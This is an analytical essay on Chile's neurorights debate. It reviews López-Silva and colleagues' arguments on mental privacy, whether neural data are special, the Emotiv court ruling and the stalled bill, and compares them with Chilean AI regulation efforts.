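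They use familiar arguments from the philosophy of mind to separate the mental from the neural. Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact about what happens in the brain when a person sees red and still not know what seeing red is like. López-Silva and Madrid add that if neural activity causes mental states, it cannot be identical with them, since a cause is not its own effect. This argument would not persuade anyone who thinks the two are identical, because that person denies that one causes the other.

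Their example of pain is more convincing. When one person hurts another, certain neurons must fire for the victim to feel it. But the law punishes the attacker for the pain, because somebody suffers it, and not for the firing of the neurons, which the victim knows nothing about.

The example shows that the law is ultimately meant to protect something other than neural activity, but not that the drafters confused the two. Lawmakers often protect one thing by regulating another, as when they set speed limits to protect lives. Neurotechnology works on the brain, so a law against its misuse has to deal with the brain somewhere. In their 2021 article, López-Silva and Madrid had themselves concluded that neurorights could protect only the publicly observable side of experience, because the private side is inaccessible to science. On that view, it makes sense for the bill to define neural data.

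### Brains and persons

López-Silva and Madrid see the bill as an example of the mereological fallacy, a term from the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and the fallacy is to credit a part with something that only the whole can have. People, not their brains, feel pain, make free choices and hold rights. They therefore propose that lawmakers treat the mind as a property of persons rather than brains. Persons have both physical and mental characteristics, and the law already recognizes them as holders of rights.

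This is the most useful idea in the article, partly because it does not depend on Jackson's argument. Someone who believes the mind is entirely physical can agree that the person, not the brain, feels pain. Indeed, Bennett and Hacker reject much of the talk of "what it is like" on which López-Silva and Madrid rely elsewhere in the article. Legislators could adopt the proposal without taking sides on the mind–body problem. The bioethics scholars Sofía Salas and Juan Alberto Lecaros raise a similar objection to the Chilean legislation, arguing that the mind is in the whole individual, not in the brain.

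López-Silva had also criticized the bill's unclear notion of mind in his own 2022 chapter in the book he edited with Luca Valera. In it, he explored a concept of mind with anthropological, biological and subjective elements. This concept describes more fully what people want to protect, but it would be harder to put into a statute.

López-Silva and Madrid illustrate the practical stakes with an invented social network called NeuroMatch, which introduces people whose neural data are similar. A user named Martín accepts its privacy terms, and the company stores his data. A hacker breaks into the database and uses Martín's phone to send recoded electrical impulses that reprogram his behaviour. In court, the defence argues that a mind is just a set of observable behaviours. Martín noticed nothing, reports no distress and regards his behaviour as his own, so the defence claims that nobody has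 harmed his mind.

López-Silva and Madrid acknowledge that the hacker is still guilty of accessing the data without permission, but they worry about how a court would weigh the rest of the case. Article 21 of Chile's Civil Code tells judges to give technical words the meaning that experts in the field give them. Experts on the mind disagree about what "mental" means, so a law that leaves the word undefined would bring their disagreement into court.

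In a second example, which gets less attention, someone agrees to have their brain reprogrammed to cure alcoholism, and a negligent team leaves them unable to control their will. This person consented but was psychologically harmed, unlike Martín, who did not consent but has suffered no harm that he can feel. López-Silva and Madrid suggest treating reprogramming without consent as the main offence and psychological damage as an aggravating factor, which requires courts to be able to distinguish the two.

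### Speculative dangers and redundant rights

Several Chilean legal scholars think the whole enterprise was a mistake. Ricardo Salas, Alejandra Zúñiga Fajuri and Luis Villavicencio argue in an article that the two proposals rest on philosophical simplifications and use unsuitable means against old threats to people's rights. Belisario and colleagues develop the objection, arguing that the dangers peculiar to neurotechnology are speculative and that existing rights would cover them if they came about. In their view, a machine that read thoughts would not change the right to privacy, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They list Chilean laws that already regulate biomedical research, informed consent and sensitive data. They also quote the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who warns against mistaking expertise in neuroscience for expertise in regulation.

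Belisario and colleagues set out to show that politicians had used neurorights as a political tool, and they leave out authors who think the reforms brought benefits. Their argument for redundancy is still strong, and López-Silva and Madrid had already made much of the same argument in 2021.

López-Silva's own examples are more open to the charge of speculation. For Martín's phone to control him, somebody would have to identify the neural activity behind particular actions, encode it, and reproduce it in the right neurons from outside the skull. In a footnote, López-Silva and Madrid defend the scenario by saying that scientists connected with the Brain Activity Map, an American project to record the activity of neural circuits, expect this kind of thing. But this only repeats the predictions of the project's advocates. The 2021 article has a cruder version, in which whoever holds a database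 of recorded movements can make a person stab somebody. It assumes that human brains are similar enough for one person's recording to work in another. López-Silva and Madrid call this a caricature worthy of science fiction, but add that it may be closer than people think. Near the end of the article, they warn that much of the knowledge in the field is still hypothetical.

The NeuroMatch thought experiment is unlikely, but it clarifies the difference between harm that a victim feels and harm that they don't. However, it is poor evidence that Chile needed to legislate quickly. The botched treatment example is more realistic, since surgeons already implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, and doctors have reported impulsive behaviour and mania in some of these patients. But the other objection applies to it, because a patient harmed by a negligent medical team can already sue.

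The threat to privacy is the least speculative part of the debate. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court held that a company had violated a user's rights by storing his brain data, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. The case for protecting such data holds even if no one can control a person through a phone.

Some of the bill's harms would also be immediate. López-Silva and Madrid endorse a warning from a group of Chilean medical researchers about the bill's third article, which would prohibit certain interventions in patients who cannot consent. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and a brain–computer interface may be their only way to communicate. They cannot give consent until they have the device. Belisario and colleagues add that the bill's broad definition of neurotechnology could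 cover electroconvulsive therapy and deep brain stimulation, and that a patient who has just had a stroke may be unable to consent. López-Silva and Madrid had not seen this problem in 2021, when they recommended that consent always be express and come from a legally capable person, a rule that, taken literally, would exclude many of the same patients.

### His verdict on the amendment

After Congress passed the amendment, López Silva and Madrid repeated that it had not been technically necessary and still warned against "rights inflation", adding new rights when courts could derive them from existing ones. But they liked the result better than the original proposal. They approved of leaving out "mental integrity" and similar terms, which a joint committee of the two chambers had justified as a "more pragmatic and broad" solution. They also liked that the new paragraph was placed beside the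 guarantee of physical and psychic integrity, because this treats the person as a unity. And they welcomed the statement that technology must serve people, which fits their own proposal about the mind.

They even call the amendment fortunate to the extent that it makes up for the law's failure to protect thoughts before people express them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same article, that the constitution's protection of personal data was already sufficient. They could resolve this by saying that the old guarantees covered the mind in principle but that courts might have been slow to recognize this. In that case the amendment is useful as an instruction to judges, which is close to what they had wanted from a statute.

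They go too far when they read a philosophy of mind into the text, having just praised Congress for keeping disputes about the mind out of the constitution. They think the wording leaves room for the idea that the human mind has both material and spiritual causes, contrary to the physicalism of some scientists and legislators. The wording does allow that idea, but it is equally compatible with physicalism.

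The amendment leaves the hardest questions to later legislation, and López-Silva and Madrid expected the courts to face them if Congress did not. They suggested that any law specifying the new protections should require more than the usual majority. López-Silva has since become more wary of legislating early. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a commentary in his 2025 book includes "the consequences of rushed regulation" among the lessons other countries can learn from Latin America. In *A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile*, a chapter of the same book, Wajnerman Paz, Fuentes Muñoz and colleagues, including López-Silva, turn the 2021 argument about Chile into a general rule that lawmakers should avoid creating new fundamental rights wherever existing law can protect the mind.

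## Mental privacy, new rights and the comparison with AI regulation

Whether existing law can protect the mind depends partly on how neurotechnology threatens it. In *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*, López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnár-Gábor (2024) look for threats that no other technology poses. They divide the debate over mental privacy into three camps. Sceptics think neurotechnology poses no real threat. Conservatives think the threat is real but that existing law can deal with it, perhaps with small additions. Liberals think the threat calls for new rules, which may include new human rights. By these definitions, López-Silva's 2021 article with Madrid was conservative about the constitution, although it recommended a new statute.

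### Four sceptical arguments

The philosopher Amihud Gilead argues that nobody can breach mental privacy in the way people fear. He reasons that no one else can have a person's experiences, so an observer who records that person's brain still has no access to the experiences.

López-Silva and colleagues reply that a conscious state has a content as well as a subjective feel. Researchers have used brain imaging to identify which picture a person saw from a large set that was new to the decoder. An observer might similarly find out what I think of a colleague without knowing what it is like for me to think it. This is a good reply, since people who keep an opinion secret mainly want others not to know what it is. But it marks a change in López-Silva's position. In a 2022 article, he and Madrid insisted on separating the mental from the neural, while the 2024 article treats brain activity as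 just as much a part of a conscious state as its subjective feel.

Jesper Ryberg argues almost the opposite of Gilead. People routinely work out each other's thoughts from faces, words and behaviour without asking permission. If this is harmless, Ryberg sees no reason to object when a machine does the same.

The best reply is that people can usually defend themselves against ordinary mind-reading by controlling what they say and do, whereas a device that records brain activity could remove that defence. López-Silva and colleagues also point out that murder is common and still wrong, but most people think ordinary mind-reading is not wrong, so the comparison proves little. They further suggest that everyday categories such as belief and desire may not refer to anything real, in which case only neurotechnology could reach the states that make up a mind. But then most of the secrets people want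 to keep would not exist, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with López-Silva's view that delusions are beliefs.

The other two arguments are empirical. Gerben Meynen doubts that decoders would work outside the laboratory, where people's thoughts aren't limited to a set list of options. In many experiments, the participant and the algorithm choose from the same short list, and the algorithm relies on earlier recordings of that person's response to each option.

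López-Silva and colleagues answer that newer methods can handle thousands of categories and that companies are trying hard to go further. They mention the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, who could reportedly move a computer mouse by thought in February 2024. The Neuralink case is weaker evidence than the imaging experiments, because detecting an intention to move a cursor is very different from detecting an opinion.

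Decoding has advanced since then. Lee reports in *The Neurotechnology Race Has Begun* that by August 2025, brain–computer interfaces could decode inner speech with about 74% accuracy. The participants had severe paralysis and electrodes implanted in their brains, so the result is weak evidence of what a consumer headset could pick up. Lee also describes systems that start decoding only when the user thinks of a keyword, but objects that a device must monitor brain activity constantly to recognize it. Meynen's doubts about everyday mind-reading are still partly justified, but the claim that unspoken words cannot be decoded is no longer plausible.

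López-Silva and colleagues also argue that lawmakers should act before the technology matures. They draw on David Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and that by then it is hard to control. They give the example of Facebook, where governments began to worry seriously about privacy on social networks only after the damage had started. They therefore prefer an early decision based on incomplete information to a better-informed one that comes too late.

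This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't show what lawmakers should do. Chile's neurorights bill was an early decision on incomplete information, and its first version might have prevented some paralysed patients from using the devices they need to communicate. Early rules are safest when they are narrow or easy to change, which is a good reason to keep them out of the constitution.

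The last sceptical argument is that digital rights might do more good than rules about neurotechnology. Companies can already infer a great deal about people's minds without any data from their brains, and this may be the greater danger today. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed, for example, that Facebook Likes could predict people's sexual orientation, political views, personality traits and drug use.

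López-Silva and colleagues reply that governments can work on both problems at once. They add that if mental privacy covers anything that reveals the mind, psychological profiling is another reason to protect it.

### Protection beyond brain devices

One objection to that reply, which other neuroethicists have raised, is that if the aim is to protect people's minds, it should not matter whether an intruder uses a brain scanner or a record of someone's clicks. Marcello Ienca, who co-wrote the 2017 list of neurorights, distinguishes "neuroprivacy", which covers brain data, from mental privacy, which covers information about the mind however it is obtained. A right limited to neural data would protect only neuroprivacy. It could also make people feel safe while companies kept profiling them in other ways, and draw attention and money away from that problem.

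This objection still partly applies to López-Silva and colleagues. Their definition of mental privacy mentions only neural data and what analysts can learn from them, but their answer to the argument about priorities relies on a wider idea of mental privacy. If that wider idea is right, a law about brain devices would cover only part of the problem.

In Chile, some people already use "neuroprotection" in a much broader sense. In the newspaper column *Neuroprotección*, the child psychiatrist Arab (2026) applies the word to social networks and other digital technology that may affect developing brains, and wants the state to carry out a neuroprotection impact assessment before it provides any digital technology to children. This usage avoids the narrowness of a law about brain devices, but it is too broad to identify a particular kind of risk, because almost everything a child does affects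 the developing brain.

### What makes neural data special

López-Silva and colleagues defend the focus on the brain by describing four features of neural data:

- **Closeness to behaviour.** Genes influence behaviour only in combination with experience, and some genetic predispositions never show themselves. Brain activity already reflects both genes and experience, so it should predict behaviour better than genetic data do.
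- **Timing.** Neural data can track mental states from moment to moment, so a device can respond to them in real time.
- **Directness.** A recording may reveal a mental state that the person has not expressed in behaviour. It may also show which neural mechanisms someone could target to alter that state.
- **Closeness to the person.** Some brain activity represents the world or the body, which makes it information *in* the brain as well as information about it. The line between a person and their data is therefore less clear than it is for a bank record.

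No single feature separates neural data from every other kind. The points about prediction and timing mostly distinguish them from genetic data, but a phone can also record behaviour from moment to moment. The most important difference from behavioural data is directness, though it is easy to exaggerate. A decoder infers mental states from patterns of brain activity, and researchers usually train it on recordings of people whose perceptions or intentions they already know. It can then infer a mental state without observing the person's behaviour at the time, but the inference can be wrong.

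From these features the article derives five risks:

| Risk | Example | What neural data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary discrimination | A school rejects a good teacher because a brain profile shows attention problems | Employers could penalize hostile feelings that workers never express |
| Stigma | People with certain brain profiles get worse access to goods and services | Detailed data could create new categories beyond today's psychiatric ones |
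| Forced self-incrimination | Investigators decode a suspect's thoughts without consent | Staying silent would no longer protect the suspect |
| Forced self-knowledge | A device confronts someone with a traumatic childhood memory | Recordings could reveal what lies outside a person's awareness |
| Loss of freedom of thought | People stop exploring their fantasies in case others detect them | Thoughts could become known before anyone expresses them |

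The risk of self-incrimination is the strongest reason to treat neural data separately. Laws against forced testimony assume that a suspect can refuse to speak, and a reliable decoder would undermine that assumption. Forced self-knowledge is the most speculative risk, and it is strange to call it a loss of privacy, since people would be learning their own secrets. Discrimination and stigma are more immediate risks, but employers and insurers could cause both with ordinary data.

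An inaccurate decoder might be as dangerous as an accurate one. An employer who believes a misleading brain profile can treat a worker unfairly without learning anything true about them. López-Silva and colleagues say little about this because they concentrate on accurate mind-reading. But a right to correct or challenge such a profile could matter as much as a right to keep neural data secret.

### Are neural data like an organ?

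The first version of the neurorights bill treated neural data as organic tissue. Its seventh article would have applied Chile's law on organ transplants and donation to collecting, storing and sharing the data. The idea came from the group around Yuste, which wanted companies to get explicit consent before collecting brain data. The group also wanted to ban the commercial transfer and use of the data, even with consent.

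López-Silva and colleagues think the comparison fails because recording a brain removes nothing from it. When a surgeon takes a biopsy, the information leaves the body in a piece of tissue. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, makes a copy. Ions carry the original signal in the brain, and electrons carry the copy in the electrodes. The recording therefore need not affect the person's physical integrity. Even if neural data are unusually close to the self, they are not an organ. López-Silva and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might do better to treat them as a special kind of sensitive data, as they do genetic data.

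López-Silva and colleagues refute the comparison, but they do not show that a market in neural data would be acceptable. Many countries forbid people to sell their votes, though a vote is not tissue either. Someone could defend a ban on sales without claiming that neural data are part of the body, by arguing that poor people would face pressure to sell their data or that buyers could use the data to manipulate sellers.

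The Senate eventually dropped the tissue comparison. Article 11 of the later version makes neural data confidential as a general rule, allows their use only for purposes the person has consented to, and classes them as sensitive data under Chile's existing privacy law. The original idea has lasted longer abroad. Lee still describes organ-like protection as an aim of Chile's legislation, and a Brazilian bill from 2021 would forbid organizations to share neural data for economic gain.

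López-Silva and colleagues insist that none of this settles the dispute between conservatives and liberals. Neural data may create dangers that legislators did not foresee, but a broadly worded law may still cover them, as López-Silva and Madrid had argued. Liberals therefore have to identify a particular risk and show that existing law fails to deal with it, while conservatives have to say which law applies and how a court would use it. López-Silva and colleagues are right to ask this of both camps, but they give too much weight to whether a danger is unique to neurotechnology. A danger that neurotechnology shares with social media may also need new law if nobody has regulated social media properly.

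### The situated approach and the Emotiv ruling

In their chapter, Wajnerman Paz and colleagues take up this challenge for Chile. They oppose the idea that neurorights should be universal and that every country should change its law to enforce them. Their "situated approach" applies the rule against unnecessary new rights to each legal system separately, so someone could be a conservative about Chile and a liberal about a country with weak privacy law.

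They find that Chilean law already gives enough protection against neurotechnological harm in most relevant cases. They also think Chile's proposals have moved from a universalist position towards a situated one during the legislative debate. The change from the transplant law to ordinary data protection is a good example of this shift. But they think the proposals still rest too little on existing Chilean law.

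The approach also gives a philosophical basis to López-Silva's *Contextualizing Neuroprotection* (2025), the book in which the chapter appears. If each country has to start from its own law, Latin America's experience can inform others without being a model to copy. Brazil's bill, for example, borrows the ban on commercial sharing from Chile's first draft, but it is more situated than Chile's bill in that it would amend the country's general data protection law rather than create a separate statute.

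Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026), in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos*, take the liberal side and regard neurorights as a new category of human rights. They argue that non-therapeutic brain devices and AI have created serious new dangers, including a gap between people with enhanced abilities and everyone else. But they say recognizing rights is not enough without effective remedies. This concession weakens the case for a new category, because a country can improve its remedies without adding to its list of rights.

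The Supreme Court's ruling of 9 August 2023 is the best available test of the situated approach. Girardi, by then a former senator, brought the case against Emotiv, an American company that sells an EEG headset called Insight. According to Stanford Law School, the court held that storing and commercializing Girardi's brain data violated his psychic integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the public health and customs authorities to ensure that the device's sale and use complied with Chilean law.

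The result mostly supports the situated approach. The constitution already protected psychic integrity and private life before the 2021 amendment, and some commentators think ordinary privacy and data protection law could have produced much the same outcome. Still, the court decided the case with the amendment in force, and nobody can be sure it would have acted as firmly without it. The case was also unusual because the claimant had helped write the amendment.

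In 2024, the public health authority decided that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than for diagnosis or treatment. The authority therefore had no ordinary power to supervise it. Insight records brain activity, and its software also produces performance scores, detects facial expressions and carries out "mental commands". The ruling clearly covers the recordings, but it is less clear how the law should treat a score that software infers from them, or who should check such scores before they harm anyone.

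Chile's constitution already requires legislators to safeguard information from brain activity, but no regulator has a clear duty to apply that protection to consumer products. A liberal might take this gap as proof that Chile needs neurorights, but a statute could give a regulator that duty without creating a fundamental right. The gap is therefore compatible with the situated approach, though it does count against any suggestion that existing law is enough.

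A data protection agency is the obvious candidate. A 2024 law creates one, but El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Congress approved a bill to postpone that law until October 2027. The government wants the agency to settle how it will apply the law before the law takes effect. For at least another ten months, the conservative case in Chile will depend on an older law and on people willing to go to court.

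### The neurorights bill in 2026

The neurorights bill could fill the gap. It has passed the Senate but is still before the Chamber of Deputies. In an article accepted in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to be revived, partly because the president had not renewed its urgency, a procedure that speeds up a bill. But Stanford Law School reports that a Chamber committee took it up again in April 2026 and scheduled a session to hear from experts, including Yuste. There was no sign of a further vote by early December 2026.

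The delay has had some benefits, since the Senate used the time to remove the tissue comparison. But more than six years after the senators filed the bill, Chile still has no statute that explains how to carry out the constitutional instruction to protect brain activity.

### The comparison with AI regulation

Chile has also been trying to regulate AI. In *AI and Neurotechnology Regulation in Chile*, Arriagada-Bruneau, Wajnerman and López-Silva (2025) compare this effort with the country's effort to regulate neurotechnology. They propose studying the politics of neurorights with a framework that other researchers developed for AI. They think it could help sort the positions in a debate that still lacks a systematic social and political analysis.

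The framework comes from *Cooling down AI regulation controversies* (2025), in which Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues analysed 51 sessions on AI legislation in Chile from 2023 and 2024. They found that participants tended to set aside difficult social and environmental issues in favour of quick agreement, and they describe three ways this happened. Participants presented AI as a neutral tool, which took responsibility away from the people who design and deploy it. Legislators favoured immediate political concerns, such as public safety, over structural ones, such as dependence on foreign technology. Industry representatives promoted ethical principles as a substitute for regulation.

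Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call these three "controversies", but Humeres and colleagues present them as ways of closing controversies. In the latter sense, the framework only partly fits neurorights, because the sponsors of the bills never treated the technology as neutral and wanted binding law rather than voluntary ethics.

The point about political priorities fits better, since Belisario and colleagues accuse politicians of using neurorights for political ends. The broader finding about quick agreement also fits better, since the constitutional amendment passed almost unanimously even though philosophers and lawyers disagreed about nearly every concept behind it. Fear of the technology probably helped to produce that consensus, as fear of controversy may have done in the AI debate.

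Humeres and colleagues also found that experts from outside computer science had less influence in the AI sessions, and that many technical experts had ties to companies. Researchers could check whether neuroscientists had a similar advantage over lawyers and clinicians in the neurorights debate. Bublitz's warning about confusing expertise in neuroscience with expertise in regulation suggests that they did, but a study of the committee records would be much better evidence.

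Chile has no AI-specific law in force, though Congress is considering a general bill inspired by the European Union's AI Act, according to *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. The AI debate has since led to a proposed new right. In July 2026, the Chamber of Deputies gave general approval, with 128 votes in favour, to a bill on AI and deepfakes that recognizes a "right to digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Under the situated approach, legislators should also ask what this right would add to Chileans' existing protections for privacy, honour and psychic integrity before creating it.
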